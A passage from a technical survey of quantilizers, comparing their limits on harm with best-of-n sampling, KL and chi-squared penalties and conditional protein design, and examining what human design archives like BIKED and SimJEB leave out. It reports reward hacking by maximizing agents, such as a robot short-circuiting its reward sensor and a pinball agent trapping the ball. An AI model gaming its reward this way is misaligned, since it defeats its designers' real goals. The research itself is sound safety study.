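The limit is the same because neither rule makes any design more than ten times as probable as before. The actual harm falls by four fifths because trimming replaces heater E with more of the much safer heater C. Trimming reduces harm when the discarded designs are more harmful on average than the designs that replace them at the bottom of the kept range. If E were the safest heater, trimming would lower the score and increase the harm. An engineer who knows nothing about which designs are more harmful has no reason to trim, because trimming lowers the expected score without improving the guarantee.

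Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, derives trimming from a different assumption about the score. The paper replaces the single score with a range of possible values for each option, narrow where the evidence is good and wide where it is poor. It assumes that, given these ranges, true values are not too surprising on average over the base distribution, and looks for the rule with the highest expected value in the worst case. The worst case can be pictured as an opponent who lowers the values of options using a limited budget of surprise. Lowering a value far below its estimate uses up a lot of the budget if the estimate is precise, but little if it is vague. The best rule is often a quantilizer, but it discards the top of the ranking if the estimates there are too vague. Under the simpler bound on average error in *Another view of quantilizers*, the best rule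 is always a quantilizer.

Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *AISC team report*, calculated when options with high scores are worse than those with middling scores. They treated each score as the true value plus an independent error and worked out the expected true value at each score. In one example, where the errors followed a bell curve whose width varied at random between options, expected true value peaked at modest scores, then fell back towards the average of all options. A modest score can be good evidence of value, but an extreme score is more likely to come from an option whose score is unreliable. In another example, the errors clustered around several different values, and expected true value rose and fell repeatedly as the score increased, so excluding only the highest scores would not have removed all the bad regions.

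In the first example, the highest scorers are no worse on average than a random choice. Trimming them recovers value that strong selection would waste, but it doesn't prevent a catastrophe. Heater E is different because its high score and its danger go together.

Hsu and colleagues base the degree of caution on how scores are distributed. For each question, their method estimates how the candidate answers are spread near the maximum score. It strongly favours the top scorers when very high scores are rare, and favours them less when many answers score near the maximum. The method outperformed fixed rules on tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences. But it uses only scores, so it would treat two catalogues with identical scores the same way even if their injury rates were completely different.

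### Parts chosen separately

The limit on harm described so far applies when a quantilizer chooses a complete design in one draw. Engineers often choose parts separately, and the limits on those separate choices don't apply to the combination.

In each of the two games in Taylor's example, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much as a reward. The base distribution is uniform, so every number is equally likely, and q is 12.5 percent. A quantilizer that selects in each game separately draws both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. One that selects the pair as a whole draws from the best 12.5 percent of pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5.

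Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers exceed 0.875. Under the base distribution, this happens in one draw out of 64. Under separate selection it happens every time, which is 64 times the base rate. Under joint selection it happens in one draw out of eight, which is eight times the base rate, or 1/q. The average total reward is about 1.67 with joint selection and 1.875 with separate selection, but much of the extra reward comes from selecting harder than the stated q suggests.

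The gap widens quickly as the number of parts increases. Suppose a heater has an element, a thermostat and a casing. In the best-scoring 1 percent of each, the elements run very hot, the thermostats are cheap and slow to react, and the casings are very thin. Any two of these are safe together, but all three start a fire. If people combined parts at random, one heater in a million would have all three. An engineer who selects each part separately at q = 0.01 gets all three every time, so the risk of fire rises a millionfold even though no part is more than 100 times as probable as before. Selecting the whole heater at q = 0.01 would produce the dangerous combination with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

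Engineers choose parts that work together, and would normally put a thicker casing around a hotter element. If none of them ever combined those three parts, a quantilizer over complete human heaters could not choose the dangerous heater, just as it could not choose heater F. Choosing each part separately would still produce the dangerous heater every time, because it discards what engineers know about which parts belong together.

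One could keep the multiplier at 100 by selecting less strongly for each part. With three parts, each would need a q of about 0.215, the cube root of 0.01. With 100 parts, each would need about 0.955, so selection would discard less than 5 percent of the options for each part. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle badly. A reply to Altair makes the similar point that 100 actions at the 99th percentile do not add up to a 99th-percentile plan, and that they soon lead somewhere no human would have gone. The reply suggests that such moderation might still help when the aim is to do something new, but without the quantilizer's guarantee.

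Selecting parts separately is safe when their harms add. If a casing's sharp edges cut people and a thermostat contains mercury, the total harm is the sum of the two. Selecting each part at q = 0.01 multiplies each harm by at most 100, so the total is also multiplied by at most 100.

Taylor warned against assuming that harms add, with the example of a program that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records a million trades as ones and zeros, then runs the result as software. One sequence is the code for a dangerous AI. If the base distribution makes buying and selling equally likely, fixing any one trade only doubles its probability. Under a limit that assumes additive harm, the dangerous sequence would therefore count as at most twice as harmful as random trading. The example shows how badly the assumption can fail, although Taylor notes that selecting each trade by its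 score wouldn't lead to that sequence.

Gillen suggests making a joint selection by drawing the parts one at a time, with the probabilities for each part depending on those already drawn. In Taylor's games, if the first number is 0.6, the second must be at least 0.9, but if the first is 1, the second can be as low as 0.5. The first draw must also favour high numbers, because they allow a wider range for the second. If these probabilities are exact, the result is the same as drawing the pair at once. A commenter on Gillen's post asked whether exact ways of dividing up a choice might be rare, in which case the original problem would return.

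### Sequences of decisions

*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) and an earlier post extended quantilization to sequences of decisions. They use a Markov decision process, in which a system moves among finitely many states. At each step it takes an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. Every state has a known reward and an unknown penalty of zero or more. A reference policy, which is a trusted rule for choosing actions, replaces the base distribution, and the average penalty under this policy is at most η. The averages for reward and penalty can both give less weight to later steps.

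Kosoy looked for the policy with the highest guaranteed reward after subtracting the penalty. A policy's guarantee is its average reward minus ηt, where t is the largest factor by which the policy increases the share of time spent in any state. This deduction has the same form as k/q for a single draw, but the likelihood ratio now compares the time spent in each state. A hundred small departures from the reference policy can lead to a state that was very rare under it, and t reflects the whole increase. If the reference policy never visits a state, a policy that does visit it has no guarantee, as with heater F.

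Kosoy calls the best policy quantilal. It is more complicated than a draw from the best-scoring states, because the system can't always move directly to those states. Like a quantilizer, it may have to choose at random. If the weight on later steps shrinks by a constant factor at each step, the policy depends only on the current state. A computer can find it in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy proved this first for close approximations and then for the exact policy.

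We can apply this to the three-part heater by treating each stage of the design as a state. The final state must record all three parts so that we can penalize the dangerous combination alone. With 100 versions of each part, there are a million finished heaters, and every additional part multiplies that number by 100. A method whose computation grows as a power of the number of states therefore soon becomes impractical. If the parts' harms just add up, each state can record only the latest part, and 300 states are enough.

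## Ways of sampling from the top, and which of them keep the limit

The quantilizer defined so far sorts a complete list of designs with known probabilities. Nobody can list every heater that engineers might design, so a practical procedure has to work from samples. Researchers who select answers from language models or design new proteins already use several such procedures. Most are designed to stay close to the base distribution, but only some keep the limit on harm, even when the samples come exactly from the base (errors in the base are a separate problem).

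### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n designs from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Its harm multiplier is at most n. The procedure can output design x only if at least one of the n draws was x. Each draw is x with probability P(x), and the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the procedure outputs x with probability at most nP(x).

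The proof doesn't use the score, so it holds for any way of choosing among the n draws, however bad the score is. This includes the method in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which is more likely to choose a draw the higher its score, instead of always taking the highest.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of choosing each design when no two designs tie. For a design that scores x, it is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than x, raised to the power n, minus the chance that a single draw scores strictly lower than x, also raised to the power n. For heater E with n = 10, this gives 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent.

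| Procedure | B | C | D | E | Expected score | Expected hidden harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 10.6% | 49.1% | 30.6% | 9.6% | 3.39 | 0.0227 | 0.0255 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 3.6 | 0.0245 | 0.0255 |
| Random pick from the top 10 of 100 | 0.04% | 50.1% | 39.8% | 10.0% | 3.60 | 0.0245 | 0.0255 |
| Best of 100 | 0% | 0.6% | 36.0% | 63.4% | 4.63 | 0.130 | 0.255 |
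| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5 | 0.2 | 0.255 |

Best-of-n has a lower expected score than the quantilizer with the same multiplier because sometimes it draws nothing better than A or B. With ten draws, this happens about one time in nine.

The third row of the table shows a remedy from Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. The procedure draws n designs and picks one at random from the k that score best, so its multiplier is at most n/k. On average, nP(x) of the draws are x, and each draw has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so the procedure outputs x with probability at most nP(x)/k. The limit holds exactly for any number of draws, and a larger sample brings the result closer to a true quantilizer. With best-of-n, every extra draw raises the multiplier.

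Sriraman and Block, who do not cite Taylor, arrived at the quantilizer by looking for the distribution with the highest expected score after a penalty. The penalty applies only to the part of each likelihood ratio above some number M, and it is heavy enough that exceeding M never improves the penalized score. The solution is to draw from the top 1/M of the base.

All these procedures need at least about 1/q draws. If scoring one design takes an hour of simulation, selecting a single design at q = 0.0001 takes more than a year on one computer. Sriraman and Block prove that no method that only samples and scores can do much better in the worst case, because it needs roughly M draws to compete with a rule that makes designs up to M times as probable.

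A limit on the number of draws also provides protection. An engineer who can make only a thousand draws, and must build one of them, can't exceed a multiplier of a thousand, whatever the selection rule. But the protection disappears if the program then modifies the designs it has drawn, as evolutionary and gradient-based searches do, because the modified design may be one that the base would almost never produce.

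### Conditional generation in protein design

Protein designers reached much the same procedure from a different starting point. *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) assumes that the designer has a generative model of realistic proteins and an "oracle", a program that predicts a property such as fluorescence. Oracles can be badly wrong about proteins unlike those they were trained on, so a direct search for the highest prediction may end with a protein that won't fold. Brookes and colleagues instead try to sample from the generative model's distribution conditional on the property passing a threshold.

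Let q be the chance that a design drawn from the generative model passes. Conditioning on passing gives each passing design probability P(x)/q and every other design probability zero. This is a quantilizer with the generative model as its base, except that the designer chooses the threshold, which determines q. Requiring a heater to score at least 4 gives q = 0.05, with an 80 percent chance of drawing D and a 20 percent chance of drawing E. If the threshold is 6, no human heater passes, so there is nothing to draw from.

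If an oracle is uncertain, design x passes with probability s(x). The probability of drawing x is then P(x)s(x)/q, where q is the overall probability of passing. Since s(x) is at most 1, the limit still holds.

The simplest way to draw such a sample is to keep drawing designs until one passes. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat and show that it takes 1/q draws on average. The harm multiplier is also 1/q, so a designer can judge how much protection is left from the average number of draws. A threshold that takes a million draws on average has a multiplier of a million. Single runs vary a lot. At q = 0.01 the average is 100 draws, but one run in twenty takes more than 298.

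Brookes and colleagues expect the chance of passing to be far too small for repeated sampling to work. They write that in most interesting design problems the desired set is "exceedingly rare", and add in a footnote that the problem would otherwise be easy and need no special method. Protein designers using the method in this way would need a q so small that the limit on harm gives little protection.

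To reach such rare designs, the method starts with a lower threshold and raises it in stages. At each stage it draws designs from a second generative model, the search model, and retrains that model on the ones likely to pass. It also weights each design by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the current search model. The weights stop the search from drifting from the original base.

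Without them, the multiplier compounds with each round. Suppose a program keeps the top tenth of its samples, retrains on them perfectly and repeats. After six rounds it is drawing from the top millionth of the original base, although no single round looked extreme. Brookes and colleagues describe a somewhat similar 2019 method by Gupta and Zou, which gradually replaces the training data with the model's own high-scoring samples and relies on stopping early to stay near the original examples. The method in *Design by adaptive sampling* (2018) does not use the original model as a constraint. With a perfect oracle, a flexible enough generative model and a very narrow target, it would collapse onto a single point, as a maximizer does.

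Even with the weights, the limit applies to the target distribution, which the search model only approximates. Training minimizes the KL divergence from the target to the search model. A search model that puts 1 percent of its probability on designs outside the target, and otherwise matches it, has a divergence of only 0.01. Those designs could be ones the base hardly ever produces.

### Penalties on KL divergence

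A common way to keep a language model close to its base model is to train it to maximize a score minus a penalty on KL divergence, which is the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over designs x drawn from the new model's distribution Q, where P is the base model's distribution. Because the penalty is on an average, it doesn't cap Q(x)/P(x) for any single design.

Suppose that one human design in 10,000 is harmful. A quantilizer that keeps exactly the top 1 percent has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It can't raise the chance of harm above 1 percent. Now take any other rule with the same budget of 4.6 nats. The cheapest way to raise the chance of harm to some level is to scale up all the harmful designs equally and scale down the rest equally. For a chance of 57.4 percent, the harmful designs become 5,740 times as probable, and the divergence is

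0.574 × ln 5,740 + 0.426 × ln(0.426/0.9999) ≈ 4.97 − 0.36 ≈ 4.6.

The budget therefore permits harm more than half the time.

A rule can do this only by favouring harmful designs, which it will if they happen to score well. The distribution with the highest expected score for a given KL divergence is found by multiplying each base probability by e^(score/β), then rescaling so that the total is 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty. With β = 1, the heaters' probabilities are 13 percent for A, 22 percent for B, 29 percent for C, 21 percent for D and 14 percent for E. The KL divergence is 0.693, almost exactly that of a quantilizer with q = 0.5. But this rule makes heater E more than 14 times as probable, while the quantilizer only doubles its probability, and expected harm is 0.031 instead of 0.0051. The rule's expected score is 3.02, compared with 2.52 for that quantilizer, but a quantilizer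 with q = 0.1 has a higher expected score, 3.6, and lower expected harm, 0.0245.

Best-of-n also looks better than a quantilizer when the two are compared at the same KL divergence, but it has a larger multiplier. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. When every design is individually rare, best-of-26 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 both have a divergence of about 2.3. Best-of-26 outscores a random draw from the base 96.3 percent of the time, and the quantilizer does so 95 percent of the time. The multiplier is close to 26 for best-of-26 and 10 for the quantilizer. Beirami and colleagues prefer best-of-n on this comparison because they use a small divergence as a sign that the model has kept its general abilities, but the multiplier matters more to someone worried about rare harms.

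The gap between the two measures is widest when scores have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues show how a rule can exploit these errors. Suppose a design's score exceeds t with probability 1/t², and a rule raises that probability to 10/t. The average score rises by about 20 for any large t, but the KL divergence shrinks as t grows, from about 0.08 at t = 1,000 to about 0.00015 at t = 1,000,000. A penalty on KL divergence therefore does little to prevent a rule from favoring designs with extremely high scores.

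Heavy-tailed errors also undermine the benefits of a quantilizer, but not its limit on harm. Kwa and colleagues consider designs whose score is their true value plus an independent error, and select those that score above a threshold. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the average true value of the selected designs falls back to that of the base as the threshold rises. The average can instead grow without bound if the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit.

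They also looked for heavy tails in two programs that score language-model answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too, although one test on 30,000 random strings was ambiguous. These results don't cover the simulators that engineers use to score brackets or heaters.

### Penalties on chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence, written χ², is the average of (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)² over the base distribution. It increases with the likelihood ratio itself, while KL divergence increases only with the ratio's logarithm, so χ² penalizes large ratios much more heavily.

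It also gives a limit on harm. If μ is the base rate of harm, the increase in expected harm is

Σ P(x) × (Q(x)/P(x) − 1) × (h(x) − μ).

Subtracting μ does not change the total, because the first bracket averages zero over the base. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Expected harm therefore exceeds the base rate by at most √(χ² × the variance of harm), where the variance is the average of (h(x) − μ)² over the base.

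This limit applies to any selection rule whose χ² is known. A quantilizer that keeps exactly a fraction q has χ² = 1/q − 1, and for a quantilizer this limit is slightly tighter than the root-mean-square limit described earlier. For the heaters, the two limits are almost equal.

The next table gives the highest chance of harm that each kind of restriction allows when set at the value for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

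| Restriction | Base chance of harm 1 in 10,000 | Base chance of harm 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Every likelihood ratio at most 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| χ² at most 99 | 10% | 1% |
| KL divergence at most 4.6 | 57% | 38% |

When harm becomes a hundred times rarer, the limit on harm becomes a hundred times lower under the cap on ratios, ten times lower under the χ² restriction, and only slightly lower under the KL restriction. A χ² penalty is a compromise between the other two, but it gives no limit if the variance of harm is infinite.

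*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same inequality to limit losses of true value. It assumes a correlation r between the score and the true value over the base distribution. The gain in true value, with both gains measured in standard deviations, is then at least (gain in score − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and r is 0.8. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 raises the average score by 1.4 standard deviations and has a χ² of 4, so the gain in true value is at least 0.25. At q = 0.1 the score rises by more, but the lower bound on the gain in true value falls slightly below zero.

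Laidlaw and colleagues also trained AI systems with both kinds of penalty in five simulated tasks, including traffic control and insulin dosing. In the insulin task, the score gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. Training on that score without a penalty gave a true reward of −599,000, far worse than the base policy's −72,600. The best KL penalty gave −48,900 and the best χ² penalty −47,600. The best χ² penalty beat the best KL penalty in four of the five tasks, sometimes by a small margin. Either penalty prevented the collapse, provided it was tuned well and applied to how often the system visited each state.

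Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply a χ² penalty without any training. Their method discards answers that score below a cut-off and makes the likelihood ratio of the rest rise linearly with the score. With a cut-off at 2, heaters C, D and E have ratios in the proportion 1 to 2 to 3 and are drawn 58, 31 and 12 percent of the time. Heater E becomes 11.5 times as probable. The ratio can't exceed its value at the highest possible score, so this method also has a harm multiplier.

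Huang and colleagues prove that, for a given mean squared error in the score, best-of-n can lose more and more true value as n grows, while their method's guarantee doesn't worsen with extra samples. In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, but their method's accuracy did not fall.

Sriraman and Block dispute the conclusion that best-of-n is inferior. They measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is truly better than a random draw from the base. By that measure, best-of-n is close to the best possible method if n is well chosen, and the χ² method can be much worse than a quantilizer. They also note that in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, well-tuned best-of-n mostly matched or beat the more complicated method in accuracy or computation required.

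Win rate is a poor measure of safety, though, because it doesn't reflect how bad a losing design is. A heater that burns down a district loses a comparison just as one that is slightly noisier than the one it is compared with does. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that errors confined to a few rare answers hardly affect win rate, even when they greatly affect the average reward. Their results therefore support the quantilizer as a way of getting good designs, but the case for its safety still depends on the cap on likelihood ratios.

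### Early experiments with quantilizers

Two groups tested quantilizers directly in the first few years after Taylor's proposal, both on AI systems in simple simulated worlds. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied a system whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. Their quantilizer visits every state, lists those with observed reward above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there.

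The guarantee assumes that good states are common, so that, for example, at least half of all states have a true reward of 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. If a fraction c of states is corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √c, and the average loss compared with perfect behaviour is at most 1 − (1 − √c)². With 0.1 percent of states corrupt, the loss is at most about 0.06. The quantilizer then keeps at least 3.2 percent of the states, so its multiplier is at most about 32 and the chance of landing in a corrupt state is at most 3.2 percent. The base distribution is uniform over states and uses no human examples.

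Random choice alone doesn't give this protection. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. An agent that mixes in random actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, because most actions lead there. A quantilizer that chooses between the two states picks each half the time.

They also ran a small experiment on a grid with one corrupt tile, which appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing, and one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each. A standard reward-maximizing learner spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.03 or less. With four good tiles, quantilizers averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, which is close to the 0.72 expected from an even choice among the five high-scoring tiles. With only one good tile, an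 even choice would give 0.45, but the quantilizers averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. Results also varied widely between runs, because a quantilizer that picked the corrupt tile stayed there.

Carey tested quantilizers on human demonstrations in three computer games with deliberately flawed scores.

| Game | Human trajectories | Score | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly |
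| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the figure leans forward | Stay up and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

Carey ranked the recorded trajectories by score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared this quantilizer with a network that imitated all the trajectories and a learner that maximized the score. The maximizers gamed the score in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward until it fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers achieved a better true result than the maximizers every time.

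The quantilizers were much less successful against plain imitation. The only substantial improvement over it was in Hopper at q = 0.01, although the paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines. Larger values of q made little difference in Hopper, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball was the only game in which Taylor's guarantee applied, because its hidden value could never be positive.

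Carey notes that the guarantee covers exact sampling from the top of the base distribution, whereas these quantilizers used a network that imperfectly imitated a finite set of recordings. The number of recordings may explain part of the pattern. At q = 0.01 the network had about 38 trajectories to learn from in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

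## What records of human designs contain and leave out

The limit on harm assumes a trusted base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such distributions come from. The answer matters because a quantilizer's only information about which designs are safe comes from the base distribution.

Suppose an engineer ignores the human shares in the heater catalogue and makes all six kinds equally likely. The base rate of harm rises from 0.00255 to 0.202, because heater F, which always injures someone, now has a probability of one sixth. F also has the highest score, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it every time. The limit of 1/q times the base rate still holds, but at 2.02 injuries per heater it is too high to rule anything out.

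*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a more general result. The paper is about AI agents that seek power, but its theorem covers any choice from a finite list of outcomes. Suppose one safe shape and 99 dangerous ones each have a score, and the scores can be shuffled among the shapes. With a uniform base distribution, the shufflings that make a quantilizer more likely to pick a dangerous shape than the safe one outnumber those with the opposite effect by at least 99 to 1. The same is true of a maximizer, so selecting less strongly does not help if most of the available shapes are dangerous.

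Few random combinations of ordinary dimensions make a workable bicycle. For *BIKED++*, Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and colleagues (2024) had a program spread about 17 million designs evenly over the range of dimensions that human designers use, leaving out the most extreme 1 percent at each end. Simple geometric rules, which catch faults such as frame parts that run through each other, rejected about 92 percent of the designs. In *FRAMED*, Regenwetter, Weaver and Ahmed (2022) applied similar rules to 4,512 bicycles that people had designed, and only 222, or about 5 percent, failed. As with the three-part heater, much of the value of a human base is in how people fit parts together.

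### Public collections of designs

Large public collections of human designs are scarce. *MiDShip* (2026), which presents a dataset of ship cargo holds, notes that scripts generate many engineering datasets. According to *EngiBench* (2025), most studies of machine learning in engineering design rely on custom datasets that are often private. *PhysicsBench* (2026) reports that researchers rarely evaluate generative models on industrial CAD (computer-aided design) geometry and use academic shape collections instead. The public records of human designs described below come from a hobby archive, a contest and a software company's open library.

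Script-generated collections are tempting because they are much larger than collections of human designs. The program behind *BIKED++* produced 1.4 million bicycle designs that passed the geometric rules, compared with about 4,500 designed by people. If an engineer pooled the two sets, 99.7 percent of the base distribution would come from the script.

*BIKED* (Regenwetter, Curry and Ahmed, 2021) takes its human designs from an open archive for BikeCAD, a program that frame builders and enthusiasts use to draw bicycles. Each archive entry has a drawing file and an image, but no record of whether anyone built or rode the bicycle. Entries can also have a rating out of five, but the dataset omits the ratings because most designs had none. Regenwetter and colleagues think most of the designs are reasonably good, since users tend to post their best work and BikeCAD starts them with realistic default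 values. However, they warn that some designs are jokes and that nothing guarantees their quality.

The files also lack useful data on the thickness of tube walls, which is critical to safety. BikeCAD does not make three-dimensional models, so designers have little reason to set this thickness, and more than 99 percent of the designs have the same values. To vary the thicknesses for *FRAMED*, Regenwetter and colleagues replaced them with random ones between 0.5 and 10 millimetres, favouring thin walls. They also changed carbon-fibre and bamboo frames to aluminium, which is easier to simulate. They simulated three kinds of load on the 4,118 frames with valid geometry, and 3,419 of them, or 83 percent, failed at least one.

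The wall thicknesses were chosen at random, so that failure rate is not the failure rate of human designs. The simulation probably also overstates stresses where tubes meet, because the model has perfectly sharp corners there. Regenwetter and colleagues say that *FRAMED* is less suitable for studying existing bicycles. An engineer who used it as a base would be drawing on human judgement about a frame's outline but not about the thickness of its walls.

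A contest provides many designs for the same purpose. In 2013 General Electric (GE) and GrabCAD, an online engineering community, asked the public to redesign a bracket used to handle jet engines. The goal was the lightest bracket that would not bend permanently under four specified loads. Whalen, Beyene and Mueller (2021) report in *SimJEB* that 320 designers submitted about 700 entries. They retrieved 635 CAD files and managed to simulate 381 of them. They publish the stresses in each bracket but do not count how many brackets exceeded the permitted stress.

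GE (2013) physically tested only the ten finalist brackets. It printed them in titanium and loaded each one with between 8,000 and 9,500 pounds, and one failed. The organizers had chosen these ten as the best entries, so their failure rate may differ from that of the entries as a whole. Even if the ten had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 0.3 to 45 percent.

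A contest also changes the base. The entrants were already trying to raise the score a later search would use, and the winner cut the bracket's weight from 2,033 grams to 327. The limit on expected harm would then be 1/q times the average harm of contest entries, which may have thinner safety margins than the brackets engineers normally make.

The largest of these collections, *ABC* (Koch, Williams and colleagues, 2018), is also the least informative about safety. It contains more than a million models from the public library of Onshape, an online CAD service. Nobody curates the library, which includes many duplicates and plain boxes and cylinders, probably from novices learning the software. The models have no category labels, so a program can't look up whether a hook is for coats or for lifting engines. According to Whalen and colleagues, the fundamental problem with such collections is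 that nobody knows what conditions a part was meant for, so nobody can assess how well it performs.

*GenCAD* (2024) describes DeepCAD, a cleaned version of *ABC* that adds a "design history" for each model. The history is the sequence of drawing steps, so it contains nothing about reviews, tests or accidents.

| Dataset | Designers | Built | Results included | Share failing a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
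| *BIKED* | Frame builders and enthusiasts | Not recorded | None | 5% break geometric rules, and another 4% don't form a 3D model |
| *FRAMED* | The same people, but with random wall thicknesses | No | Simulated strength, stiffness and weight | 83% fail a simulated load |
| *SimJEB* | Contest entrants | Ten finalists | Simulated stress and displacement | Not reported for the simulations; 1 of 10 failed in the laboratory |
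| *ABC* | Onshape users | Not recorded | None | A "small percentage" have faulty geometry |

None of the four lists injuries. Even performance results are often scarce. *GenPFN* (2026) notes that engineering datasets often begin with only 10 to 1,000 evaluated designs because simulations and experiments are expensive.

### Drafts, failures and weapons

Drawing files at random makes a one-off experiment as likely to be picked as a product that millions of people use. The heaviest frame in *FRAMED*, for example, has the same chance of being drawn as a factory's best-selling road bicycle would. It is nearly three metres long and seems to be a work of art, with wheels that would rise far above the rider's head. In the simulation, the stress in the frame was more than ten times what the material can bear.

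Injury rates among products in use can understate the harm expected from a design drawn at random from an archive, because a random draw gives each design equal weight, however few units it sold. Suppose an archive has 100 heater designs. One sold a million units, each with a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone. The other 99 are hobby projects that sold ten units each, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of injury per unit. The injury rate is about 1 in 92,000 among heaters in use, but about 1 in 100 for a design drawn at random from the archive. An engineer who used the first figure to calculate the limit on harm would set it about 900 times too low, before any selection took place.

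Failed designs cause different problems depending on whether records omit them or include them without labels. If engineers deleted every failure, the remaining designs would be safer than the full set they drew, and a model that sampled exactly from them would be just as safe. But generative models never sample exactly, and without failures they have less evidence of where safe designs end and unsafe ones begin. *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (2023) found that adding more valid designs to the training data brought diminishing returns, while adding invalid designs labelled as such made the models break far fewer design rules.

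Failed designs that aren't labelled as failures stay in the base distribution as if they were good precedents, and selection can favour them. A bracket that broke because it was too thin is likely to rank near the top of a list sorted by lightness.

Archives also lose designs, and nobody records why. Many BikeCAD entries refer to an earlier design that is no longer there, and the bracket contest's website had 629 entries in 2020, down from about 700. Researchers then remove more, as Whalen and colleagues did when they dropped files that were too hard to repair or simulate, which left 60 percent of the 635.

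Removing designs can raise the average harm by a factor of at most 1/r, where r is the fraction of the original probability held by the designs that remain. This is because no remaining design becomes more than 1/r times as probable. Keeping 60 percent of the probability, for example, multiplies the average harm by at most 1.67. This limit does not apply when designs are altered, as with the random tube walls in *FRAMED*.

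Some human designs are meant to harm people. Patent files include firearms and land mines, and chemists have designed nerve agents. In these cases the designer's skill increases the harm. Selecting for a harmless purpose can still favour such designs. Some Alzheimer's medicines block the enzyme acetylcholinesterase. Nerve agents block the same enzyme very strongly, so a search for compounds that block it would rank them near the top. Filtering out weapons reduces this risk if the record has reliable labels, but *ABC* has no category labels.

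### Safety measures that are not in the file

A product's safety also depends on what people do after the drawing is finished, such as testing prototypes, certifying the design, writing instructions and replacing worn parts. One finalist broke in GE's laboratory tests, but *SimJEB* provides only each bracket's shape and simulation results, without the laboratory's findings.

Engineers can add some of these safeguards to a search. The ship structures in *MiDShip* must follow classification rules, which are written technical standards, and a program can reject any design that violates one. It is harder to add a safeguard that relies on people, such as an owner who keeps the heater away from the curtains.

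The limit on harm remains valid if the new designs get the same safeguards as the old ones. Suppose a laboratory rejects nine out of ten E heaters before anyone buys them, and none of the other kinds. If a rejected heater counts as harmless, the average harm of human designs falls from 0.00255 to 0.00075, and the limit at q = 0.1 is 0.0075. If the quantilizer's heaters also go through the laboratory, their expected harm is 0.0065, within the limit. If they are sold without this testing, their expected harm is 0.0245, more than three times the limit. It would be easy to apply the limit to untested designs by mistake, because injury statistics describe products that have already passed such tests, while the archive records only the products' shapes.

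### Asking for a particular kind of design

Engineers usually want a bicycle for a particular purpose, so a search needs a brief that states what the design is for. It should draw only from designs that fit that brief. The lightest frame to pass the simulated loads in *FRAMED* weighs 1.6 kilograms and is so small that it may have been designed for a child. It could be a good frame for a child and still be dangerous for an adult.

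Restricting the base in this way can weaken the limit considerably. Let r be the fraction of the record that fits the brief. Each design that fits has a base probability of P(x)/r, so the average harm can be as much as 1/r times the average for the whole record. Quantilizing can raise each probability by a further factor of 1/q. No design then has a probability above P(x)/(rq), so the expected harm is at most 1/(rq) times the average for the whole record.

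The bicycle classes in *BIKED* show how large this can become.

| Class | Designs out of 4,512 | 1/r | Multiplier at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1,865 | 2.4 | 24 |
| Mountain | 616 | 7.3 | 73 |
| Gravel | 19 | 237 | 2,375 |
| Cargo | 14 | 322 | 3,223 |
| Children's | 10 | 451 | 4,512 |

With ten children's bicycles, the top tenth is a single design, so the quantilizer is a maximizer over those ten. Some values of r are probably too low, because the designers chose the labels themselves and the classes overlap (a gravel bicycle is a kind of road bicycle). But real briefs are usually much more specific than a class name. If a brief has five independent requirements, each met by one design in five, r is 1/3,125 and the multiplier at q = 0.1 is 31,250.

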